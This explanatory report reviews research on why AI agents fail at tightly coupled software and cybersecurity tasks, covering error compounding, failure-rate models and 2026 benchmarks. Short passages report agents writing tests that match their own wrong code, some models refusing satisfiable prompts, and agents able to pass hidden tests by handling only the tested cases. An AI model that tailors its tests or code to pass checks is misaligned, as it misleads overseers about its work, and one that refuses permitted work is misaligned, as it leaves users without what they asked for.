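# How well AI language models handle tasks with many interacting parts, in software engineering and cybersecurity

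## What makes a task depend on many interacting components?

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text, including code. Companies and researchers now give them whole jobs in software engineering and cybersecurity, such as adding a feature to a large application or breaking into a test network to check its security. These jobs have many parts, and a model that does every part competently can still produce something that does not work. One reason is that small chances of error accumulate over many steps. The other is that the parts affect one another. Programmers had developed most of the vocabulary for describing these interactions by the 1980s.

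A component is a part of a system that people can describe and test separately. It can be as small as a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) or as large as a computer on a network. Modules, services (programs that run continuously and answer requests from other programs), and repositories (project folders that hold a program's code and its change history) fall in between.

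An interface is whatever the builder of one component must know about another to work with it, such as a data format or a function's inputs and outputs. David Parnas, who did much of the early work on dividing programs into modules, defined it as the assumptions that each programmer has to make about the other's program to show that his own is correct (quoted in Cunningham, *Revealing the Secrets of David Parnas*). These assumptions include things that a list of inputs leaves out, such as what the other program does when something goes wrong.

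Two components have a dependency when a change to one can require a change to the other. Martin Fowler's 2001 column in IEEE Software uses the same test for coupling and gives duplication as the obvious case. If two modules contain the same code, anyone who changes one copy has to change the other.

### A new format for a login token

Suppose an online shop gives each customer a login token, a short piece of text that identifies the customer so they don't have to type a password for every page. The token contains, in order, a customer number, an expiry time, and a signature that proves where the token came from. Three programs read it. The gateway, which receives all internet traffic, checks the signature and expiry time on every request. The phone app reads the expiry time to work out when the customer must log in again. The login service, which issues the tokens, also reads them when a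 phone requests a renewal.

The shop now opens in a second country and wants the gateway to send each customer to the servers for their country. So the token needs a fourth field for the customer's country, between the customer number and the expiry time. Each program needs a small edit.

Suppose each edited program reads only the new format. Each of the three programs can be in its old or new version, which makes 2³ = 8 mixes, and customers can log in only when all three are old or all three are new. In the other six mixes, some program finds a country where it expects a date, or the reverse. Even the all-new mix logs everyone out once, because their phones still hold old tokens. Parnas, Clements and Weiss, who redesigned the flight software of a US Navy aircraft, wrote in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems* (1985) that people should be able to run and test any combination of old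 and new modules as long as nobody revises the interfaces. That condition isn't met here, because the token format is an interface and the shop has revised it.

In *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a real case very close to this one, involving oauth2-proxy, which handles logins for websites, and Higress, a gateway. When a login session renewed itself, the software merged several cookies (small texts that a browser stores, often to keep a user logged in) into one line, and the login failed. Fixing this required oauth2-proxy to keep the cookies as a list and Higress to send each one separately. Either edit alone left the fault in place. To collect such tasks, Chen and colleagues applied the original developers' edits in every combination (2ᴺ for N repositories) and kept a task only if the requested behaviour failed in every combination except the complete one.

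Changing all three of the shop's programs at once is still not enough if the programmers interpret the change differently. They were told to "add the customer's country". The login service's programmer writes NL for the Netherlands, while the gateway's programmer expects the telephone prefix, 31. Both choices fit the instruction. Each programmer tests with made-up sample tokens that use their own format, so all the tests pass even though the gateway will reject every customer.

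A test that logs in on a real phone and opens a shopping basket would catch this, but it would not catch everything. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in Sentry, a set of tools for reporting program errors, that called for structured information about an error. The agent made both the sending and the receiving program use plain text instead, and the tests it wrote used plain text too, so the programs and tests agreed with one another even though all of them were wrong.

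Integration means making components that work separately also work together, so that the whole system does what its owners asked for. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels integration failures separately from defects inside the edited code. In an integration failure, the agent has not reconciled a local change with some other file, caller or rule that must always hold.

How much integration a change needs depends partly on design. If the new gateway and the new app accept both token formats, five of the eight mixes work instead of two, and the change can be made safely by updating the gateway and app first and the login service last. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open code, needed a similar plan in 2026. In April it warned developers that one type of access token, until then exactly 40 characters long, would grow to about 520 and vary in length (GitHub, 2026).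 Other people's programs could fail if they assumed the old length, checked tokens against a pattern written for it, or stored them in a database column too narrow for the new ones. GitHub had no list of those programs, and it planned a staged rollout with a trial period partly to find out who still relied on the old format. In May it gave developers a way to test the new tokens early, and eleven days later it revised the pattern it had recommended for recognising them.

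### Agents, budgets and scores

A language model by itself answers one request and stops. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line and reading the results. Given the shop's problem, an agent would open the gateway's code, edit it, run the tests, read the output and edit again. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that an agent plan toward a goal and work with little or no human oversight.

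The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold from the "harness", the code that runs the model in a loop and decides when to stop, but notes that many people use one word for everything except the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" broadly, for the tools plus the code that connects them to the model. A score measures a model and its scaffold together, and the same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold.

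Testers also limit how long an agent may work, usually with a token budget. This is the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that the agent may process in one attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that such limits keep tests affordable and comparable. With a cap of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI around $10 on average. A budget matters more when the parts depend on one another, because an agent that runs out after editing two of the shop's three programs leaves the shop in one of the six broken mixes.

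The solve rate is the share of attempts or tasks in which every required check passes. Wang and colleagues score each repository that the agent must change as 1 if all its tests pass and 0 if any fails, then multiply these scores, so a single zero makes the whole task's score zero. Some tests fail before the change and must pass after it, which shows that the new behaviour is there. Others pass before the change and must still pass after it, which catches regressions, changes that break something that worked before. The solve rate can be far below the share of tests that pass. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, with the Claude Code scaffold and six hours per task, passed 52.7% of the new-behaviour tests and solved 14% of the tasks.

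### Four meanings of "complex"

People call a task complex for at least four reasons, and a task can be extremely complex in one respect and trivial in the rest.

A task's length is its number of steps, and a long task can have few interacting parts. Renaming a thousand files so that each name begins with a date takes a thousand steps, but there is almost nothing to read, there is one rule to follow, and no file's new name affects any other's, assuming no other program looks for the files under their old names. Peng and colleagues put simple repeated tasks at the easy end of their scale for this reason. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) includes a test task that asks an agent to rename a single class (a template for program objects) in a small software package. Another file imports that class and builds on it, so the package breaks if the agent doesn't update that file too.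 This makes the single rename harder, in the sense that matters here, than renaming the thousand independent files.

A task's size is how much an agent has to read. Finding the one place in two million lines of code where a shop's software rounds prices is a large task, even though the answer is a single line number. The tasks in *Lolbench* are both large and difficult to carry out. The average one starts from a written proposal of about 5,000 words for a software system of 2.4 million lines.

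A task can also have many simultaneous requirements, but these don't always interact. A sign-up form that must reject a password on any of twelve grounds has twelve requirements, but a programmer can write and test each check separately. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements over several requests and counts a stage as correct only if everything requested so far still works. Some of these requirements interfere with each other. In a drawing program, for example, a user first asks for a menu that creates connected shapes, and later wants the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape. The later stage does not count as correct if the rerouting works but the change breaks the menu.

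Coupling is how far one part constrains another. The login-token change is high in coupling but low on everything else, with three short edits, little to read and one requirement. In *Structured design*, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) introduced coupling as a measure of how strongly a connection ties two modules together. They warned of "ripple" effects, in which a change in one module causes errors in another, whose repair causes more. If M modules share N items of data, there are N × M × (M − 1) paths along which a change or an error can spread, so three modules with 25 shared items have 150. The count is crude, since it treats every path as equally dangerous, but it shows why adding a module that uses a shared format makes a system harder to change safely than adding an independent one.

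Coupling also gets worse with scale because it becomes harder to tell which modules a change will affect. Careful inspection was enough with 25 modules or fewer, but on the aircraft project, Parnas and colleagues found it impossible to tell with hundreds. They feared working for some time before discovering that they had missed a major module.

Robert Wood's 1986 analysis of human work makes a similar division, separating component complexity (the number of acts and pieces of information) from coordinative complexity (the dependencies among the acts) and dynamic complexity (changes over time). *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) applies it to industrial tasks by counting, so a task with one act and three pieces of information scores 3 for components and 0 for coordination. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) cites the same analysis for AI agents but approximates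 complexity by the number of steps, which makes the thousand renames far more complex than the login token.

### Intrusions and patches

A person or agent can find a flaw in one program, describe it, test for it and report it while knowing little about the surrounding network. An intrusion is harder to separate from that network, because each step depends on the access gained before it. Suppose a flaw in the shop's gateway gives an attacker control of the computer it runs on. What the attacker can do next depends on what that computer stores and what it can reach. It may hold credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to other computers. These open some machines and not others, which determines whether the attacker can get near the customer database, the goal of the intrusion. A step can succeed and still be useless if it gives no access that helps the attacker continue.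 Security researchers use the term exploit chain for several weaknesses used in a row, each giving the access that the next one needs.

One simulated company network that AISI built for testing takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. The difficulty depends on both the number of steps and how much the later ones rely on what the earlier ones obtained. In the shop's format change, all the dependencies could be found in the code before anyone made an edit, whereas an attacker discovers them along the way. They can also change during the attack, since an administrator who notices something odd might change the passwords. This is roughly what Wood called dynamic complexity.

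Fixing a security flaw can also depend on many interacting components. Suppose the gateway's flaw is that it accepts tokens with an empty signature field. A one-line patch that rejects those tokens removes the flaw, and a test for the flaw confirms this. But the scanners in the shop's warehouse, which a contractor installed years ago, have always sent tokens like that, so the patch stops the shop from shipping parcels. Only a test of everything that relies on the gateway would have found this problem, and somebody would have had to remember to include the scanners.

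### A lasting weakness, or a matter of reliability

One explanation for why agents fail at tasks like these is that integration is a lasting weakness of language models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) supports this explanation with a review of agent failures. Across many tests, agents that get most individual actions right, or satisfy most individual constraints, frequently fail the task as a whole. The review proposes this pattern only as a candidate structural property. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) reports something similar for teams of agents, where one agent that breaks an agreed interface can silently cancel another's correct work.

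*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, which suits looking things up in a text but is a poor fit for state tracking, or keeping an up-to-date account of a situation as it changes. An agent halfway through the shop's edits needs to track state in this way. On this argument, a model that writes out its reasoning is using an inefficient workaround for a structural deficiency. The argument is weaker as a forecast, because a workaround that succeeds is good enough for anyone who can pay for it, and because the proposed remedy is a network with internal loops, so the weakness would last only as long as the current design.

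The rival view is that models fail at integration because of limits in reliability, budget and time. A July 2026 forum post, *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), calls reliability the biggest obstacle but also the one with the clearest improvement. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed results in AISI's cyber tests because many models stalled, struggling to track state, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Frontier models since November 2025 have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual and have solved tasks that no model had solved before. One of the earlier weaknesses AISI lists, state tracking, should stay hard according to the transformer argument. However, AISI gave the models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work, so some of the gain may come from this tool.

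The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged reliable automation of long or complex tasks infeasible "for now", which both sides could accept. They differ on what should happen next. If models have a lasting weakness in integration, they should keep doing worse on tightly coupled tasks than on loosely coupled ones of the same length and size, in each new generation and at any token budget. If the problem is reliability, that gap should close as models make fewer mistakes and get more tokens. Better scores on long tasks cannot settle the question alone, because long tasks also differ in coupling. Chen and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they left both repositories in place and asked the agent to change only one of them. AISI limits its own claim to cyber tasks, and results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete,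 suggest that the gains from very large token budgets may not hold for all software engineering.

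## Why can a model do each part and still fail the whole?

One reason is that small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a job has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, the steps don't affect one another, and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability p × p, and all n with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

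| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Checking greatly improves an agent's chance of finishing a long job. If the agent's tests catch 90% of its mistakes and it repairs those, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the rule to give the longest job an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s, which is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. For a 50% success rate, that gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. On a test made of single questions, the agent with p = 0.999 would score less than one percentage point higher, although it can do jobs ten times as long.

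The formula assumes that p never changes, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Real jobs violate all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the agent.

For the same success rate on each part, an agent completes the whole job more often when its failures occur together. If each of the online shop's three edits succeeds 80% of the time and the failures are independent, all three succeed 51% of the time. If the agent instead misunderstands the whole request one time in five and otherwise gets everything right, each edit still succeeds 80% of the time, and so does the whole job.

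If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a job, three independent attempts will produce at least one good result about 99% of the time. But retrying doesn't help with requests that the agent misreads the same way every time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied repetition to much smaller steps. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, along with the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and kept asking until one answer led all the others by three votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote that requires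 a lead of k with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). So if one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of three cuts the error rate to about one move in a billion. The system made every move correctly.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well because its steps are tiny, the position of the disks contains everything the next step needs, and the researchers had supplied the strategy. But errors still clustered on particular moves. The first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding any reply that ran long or broke the required format. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting doesn't help when every call makes the same wrong assumption. If ten calls all write a customer's country as NL, the vote is unanimous, but a gateway that expects 31 will still reject the customer.

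### Do agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to time. Using METR's data, which measure a task's length by how long a skilled human needs for it, Ord proposes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each of those human minutes. Under this assumption, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. If h is the length of task the agent completes half the time, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). Doubling a task's length therefore squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

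Ord's model predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as tasks it completes 50% of the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For 99% success, tasks would have to be about a seventieth as long as those at 50%, or under a minute of human work.

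People did better on long tasks than a constant half-life would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which should mean about 6% at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord also gave a more mundane explanation, that the curve pools people of different ability, and noted that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

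For example, suppose half the tasks are easy, so that an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Half of all attempts survive the first hour. Under the half-life rule, a quarter should survive two hours, but 41% do (the average of 0.81 and 0.01), because nearly all the attempts that survive the first hour are on easy tasks. The pooled curve therefore makes agents look less likely to fail as they go, even though the hourly risk on each task is constant.

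Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant during a task and below 1 if the risk falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For humans it was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and withdrew the claim that the risk is constant.

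That conclusion was probably premature. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of this kind can rule out a risk that rises within each task, because a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Running the same task twice can help show whether the risk rises. If the risk is constant throughout a task, the chance of succeeding at a one-hour task twice should equal the chance of succeeding at a two-hour task once, because the total risk is the same. If both one-hour attempts succeed more often than that, the risk rises as the task goes on.

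In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk of failure for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the data pointed to a rising risk. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, a check that matters because runs launched together may fail for a shared reason and bias the result. In the newer release, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If it doesn't, the result may only mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than human working time.

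So nobody yet knows whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. The half-life is still a usable rule of thumb for success rates near 50%, but a bad one for high reliability. Ord calculates that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give answers that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

### Up to twelve rules in one reply

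Time is only a rough proxy for the number of parts. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) controlled that number directly. Vasileva wrote a program that draws between one and twelve rules from a pool of 36 types, discards contradictory combinations, and puts each remaining combination into a single prompt. In her example, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter e, using no word longer than eight letters, and including the words solar, carbon and wind. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered 4,527 such prompts. Simple programs marked the answers, making 369,753 checks of individual rules.

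Each model could reply only once, with no tools and no chance to test or revise its answer. An agent with a command line could count its own paragraphs, so the results apply only to models working unaided.

When a prompt had k rules, the average chance of keeping any one of them was 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), so each added rule lowered that chance by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula on prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight rules, models kept each rule about 41% of the time and kept all eight in 5.7% of replies. The chance of keeping every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for twelve of the fifteen models.

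Vasileva reports that the failures are nearly independent. If so, all eight rules should hold together about 0.08% of the time (0.41⁸), but the measured rate is about 70 times higher.

Mixing explains most of this, just as it could explain the apparently falling risk in METR's curves. The 41% is an average over very different models. If one model keeps 80% of rules and another keeps 20%, their average is 50%, and 0.5⁸ is 0.4%. But the first model keeps all eight rules 17% of the time and the second almost never does, so their average is about 8%. Vasileva's models differed a lot: each added rule lowered the per-rule rate of Claude Opus 4.7 by about 2% and that of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 28%. Prompts differ too, because some happen to draw easy rules. Models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time, but wrote a sentence that correctly states its own length only 13% of the time.

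Some failures also occur together more often than "nearly independent" suggests. Vasileva measured the correlation between pairs of rules within each model and took the median across models. That median averaged only 0.067, but it hides the few models whose failures cluster. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a refusal breaks most of the rules at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B followed similar shares of individual rules (42% and 46%), yet Gemini satisfied every rule in 39% of prompts and Llama in 12%. Vasileva attributes such differences to how correlated each model's failures are.

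She then tried three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan first did nothing. Asking the model to check and correct its reply let it handle about one more rule. Giving it five tries and counting any success added one or two rules, about two-fifths of the gain that five independent tries would bring, because the models kept repeating the same failure. A higher token limit alone took DeepSeek V4 Pro from three rules to five, so the original limit caused part of its collapse.

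### Accumulation and interference

Eight rules can be harder to follow than one for two reasons. One is accumulation, where each part is as hard as it would be alone but more parts mean more chances to fail. The other is interference, where the parts make one another harder. Researchers can tell these apart by comparing a model's success on a part by itself with its success on the same part inside the whole.

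Vasileva's data show both. With accumulation alone, the per-rule rate would have stayed at 72% and the average reply would have followed 5.8 of the eight rules, but it followed 3.3. This comparison holds whether or not the failures are independent, and she checked that the longer prompts did not simply contain harder rules.

She attributes the failures mainly to accumulation, because she looked for particular rules that clash and found hardly any. The most strongly linked pairs of rules depended on the same feature of the text. A reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentence count, much as a wrong token format breaks every program that reads tokens. But accumulation can't explain the drop from 72% to 41%. The rules also seem to interfere with one another, with each new rule making all the others slightly harder to follow. This effect was largest for rules that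 a model has to keep track of throughout the reply. Models always produced the required number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40% of the time over the whole test.

Early mistakes can also interfere with later steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

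The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but they also did worse when it contained some. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before answering did no worse as wrong answers were added, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

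Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a similar mix in nine older and mostly small models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The pⁿ rule described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, so p was not constant. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed the next. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded every time with four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with sixteen. If the risk per link were constant, 87% at eight links would mean about 76% at sixteen.

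Interference is harder to isolate in software because researchers can't hold everything else equal as neatly, though some, such as Chen and colleagues, try to by comparing joint changes with one-sided ones.

### The case for a hard limit

Some researchers think these failures reflect more than an error rate that engineers can reduce. Their argument has four premises, some of which have held up better than others.

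A model can know both parts of an answer and still fail to combine them. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions that needed two facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose two parts it answers correctly. The gap stayed at about 40% regardless of model size. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and more kinds of question, such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth. GPT-4o failed on 49% of the questions whose parts it could answer. In the Llama 3 family, the gap shrank from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

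Errors accumulating across the parts can't explain this gap, because the researchers count only questions whose parts the model gets right, so the model must be failing to combine them. Whether a model can combine facts seems to depend on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a familiar one.

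The next premise is that models match patterns where they should follow a procedure. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and that its accuracy fell to near zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working. They concluded that models piece together fragments of calculations seen in training. These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they remain good evidence that a model can look competent over the range it has practised without having learned the method.

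The third premise is mathematical: a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. Theorists including William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have used this limit to prove that no transformer of fixed depth can determine in a single pass where five cups end up after an arbitrarily long series of swaps. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe.

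The proofs are sound, but they apply only to arbitrarily long sequences of swaps and to models that don't write down intermediate results. A network can combine a thousand swaps in ten rounds by pairing them, then pairing the results, and so on. A network with dozens of layers has room for that, although training may never find the method. When a model writes down intermediate results, each token starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the earlier results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out the computations of an ordinary computer.

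The last premise is that written reasoning fails too. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models that reason in writing on puzzles including the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues summarise the result as the models mostly succeeding up to five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models only appear to reason.

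The product rule predicts a very similar drop. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 53% with six, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. So we can't tell from the steepness of the drop whether a model has stopped reasoning or makes an occasional mistake.

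Sinha and colleagues replied that the models had the right plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. Sheraz Khan and colleagues objected that the test had denied the models tools, and a short program solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Meyerson and colleagues showed that a small model can carry out the plan correctly for a million moves if something keeps catching its errors. They supplied the plan themselves, so their result doesn't show whether models can devise one for a less familiar problem.

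### What written steps and tools change

If the limit lies in the single pass, models that write and use tools should get round it, and they largely do. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, the compositionality gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons in writing first. It fell less between DeepSeek's two models, from 41% to 31%. In the running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could chain only a handful of steps when it had to answer at once, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, could chain over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy in 2025, which under the product rule means about one error per ten thousand steps.

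Models have also improved at combining facts without writing out the steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models to answer immediately questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. This ability varies too much between models to be a fixed property of transformers, but at 34% on three steps it is still far too weak for models to do a job of any size without writing things down.

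Outside checks can help more than extra reasoning. On TravelPlanner, a test in which a model must plan a multi-day trip that meets many requirements at once, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that later reasoning models reached about 10%, and that reasoning models combined with separate programs that verify the plan reached about 65%. The largest gain came from catching errors, as the product rule would suggest.

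The argument for a hard limit therefore holds for a model that has to answer in one pass, but it is much weaker for an agent that can take notes, run code and repair its work. For such an agent, the remaining problems are reliability and cost. It still needs notes that record the right things and checks that somebody has written. TravelPlanner states its requirements in advance, so a program can test for them. But nobody had listed the shop's warehouse scanners as something the gateway must serve, and reasoning about the gateway's own code would not have revealed them.

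## How well do agents change large systems whose parts depend on each other?

In early September 2026, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts at a set of programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026). Later that month it solved 14 of the 100 tasks in *Lolbench*, which are much bigger. The developers who originally did the *Lolbench* work changed dozens of files in programs of millions of lines. Opus 5 took about ten minutes for a typical Rails attempt and nearly an hour for an average one in *Lolbench*.

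To change a large system whose parts depend on each other, an agent has to find everything the change affects, edit all of it, and keep the edits consistent. Tests from 2026 give some idea of how hard each step is.

### Putting back a missing feature

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) built the 200 tasks in *FeatureBench* by removing features from 24 widely used Python packages. To remove a feature, they ran its tests, recorded every function called, and deleted the functions that a sample of tests for other features did not need. They then checked that those other tests still passed. The agent has to write the missing code from a description of about 4,800 words, which includes the exact names, inputs and outputs of the functions that the hidden tests will call. In most tasks, the rest of the package stays in place, and the removed code averages 790 lines across 16 files. In the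 others, the agent starts from scratch.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of these tasks, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench, a standard set of mostly bug fixes that average 33 lines. Unfamiliar software doesn't explain the drop, because Opus 4.5 solved only 5.2% of the tasks from packages that SWE-bench also uses. GPT-5.1-Codex did best, with 12.5%, and no agent passed half of the new-behaviour tests.

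The most common error in Opus 4.5's failed attempts was Python's NameError, which occurs when code uses an undefined name. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to features that span several files, where the model edits one file without reconnecting it to the others. Models also tended to guess what a component in another file looked like instead of opening the file.

On a subset of 30 tasks, Zhou and colleagues varied the information they gave the agents. When the description no longer gave the functions' inputs, outputs and locations, GPT-5.1-Codex solved five tasks instead of six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved one instead of three. When the agents could read the hidden tests, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 19 and Gemini 18. A test shows exactly how other code will call a component, and an agent can run it to check whether its work is finished. But the same tests decided the score, so an agent could also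 pass by writing code that handles only the tested cases. The jump from six tasks to 19 therefore probably overstates how much good tests would help in ordinary work.

Scores have risen since February. On 18 May 2026, the scoreboard on the project page for LiberCoders' *FeatureBench* showed that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved 14 of 30 tasks, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved eight each. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had each solved six. These 30 tasks are easier than the full set of 200. With the same scaffold, Opus 4.5 solved 20% of the 30 and 10.5% of the 200. If Opus 4.7's score fell in the same proportion, it would solve about a quarter of the full set.

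Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpec*, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 200 tasks with each of five scaffolds, and it solved between 18 and 28 of them. It solved 28 with their own scaffold, which has the model write down the chain of components that each requirement depends on, then turns each chain into automatic checks for missing components, broken connections and wrong results. The checks raised the share of new-behaviour tests passed to 49.9%, from 43.4% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. It is less clear whether they help the model finish more tasks, because on a subset of 100 tasks mini-SWE-agent solved 24 and the scaffold with the checks solved 17.

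### Finding every place that has to change

Zhou and colleagues told their agents which functions to write. Open-source developers seldom start with such precise instructions. Before a large change, they often discuss a written proposal that gives the purpose and general design and leaves the details to whoever writes the code.

Peng and colleagues collected 100 such proposals, each paired with the one set of changes that later carried it out. They come from 29 systems, including Python itself, the Java development kit, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers. One proposal asks for a new Python parser, the component that works out the structure of a program's text. The original developers changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files on average, but a few very large changes raise that average. The median is about 2,800 lines in 39 files. On average, a proposal names only 7% of the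 classes that the developers changed, so the agent has to work out the rest by reading the code.

Each agent received the proposal and the code as it stood before the change. It had one attempt, six hours and no internet access. Hidden tests then checked the system's external behaviour, so a solution organised differently from the developers' could still pass. To check that the tests were strict enough, Peng and colleagues had language models write 1,688 deliberately wrong solutions. The projects' own tests caught 61% of these, and the researchers added tests until 96% were caught.

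The evaluation covered 28 agents, each a model paired with a scaffold. Six models and five scaffolds give 30 pairs, but provider problems ruled out two. Opus 5 solved between 10% and 14% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. No other model solved more than 5%, and the median agent solved 2%. The all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of these low scores. The tests also show which sections of a proposal an agent completed, and the best agent, Opus 5 with the Claude Code scaffold, completed 26% of them.

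That agent also caused regressions. Only 73% of the tests that passed before its changes still passed afterward. This figure pools the tests of all 100 tasks, and a change that stops a system from starting fails all of that system's tests at once, so the figure doesn't mean that each attempt broke a quarter of what worked.

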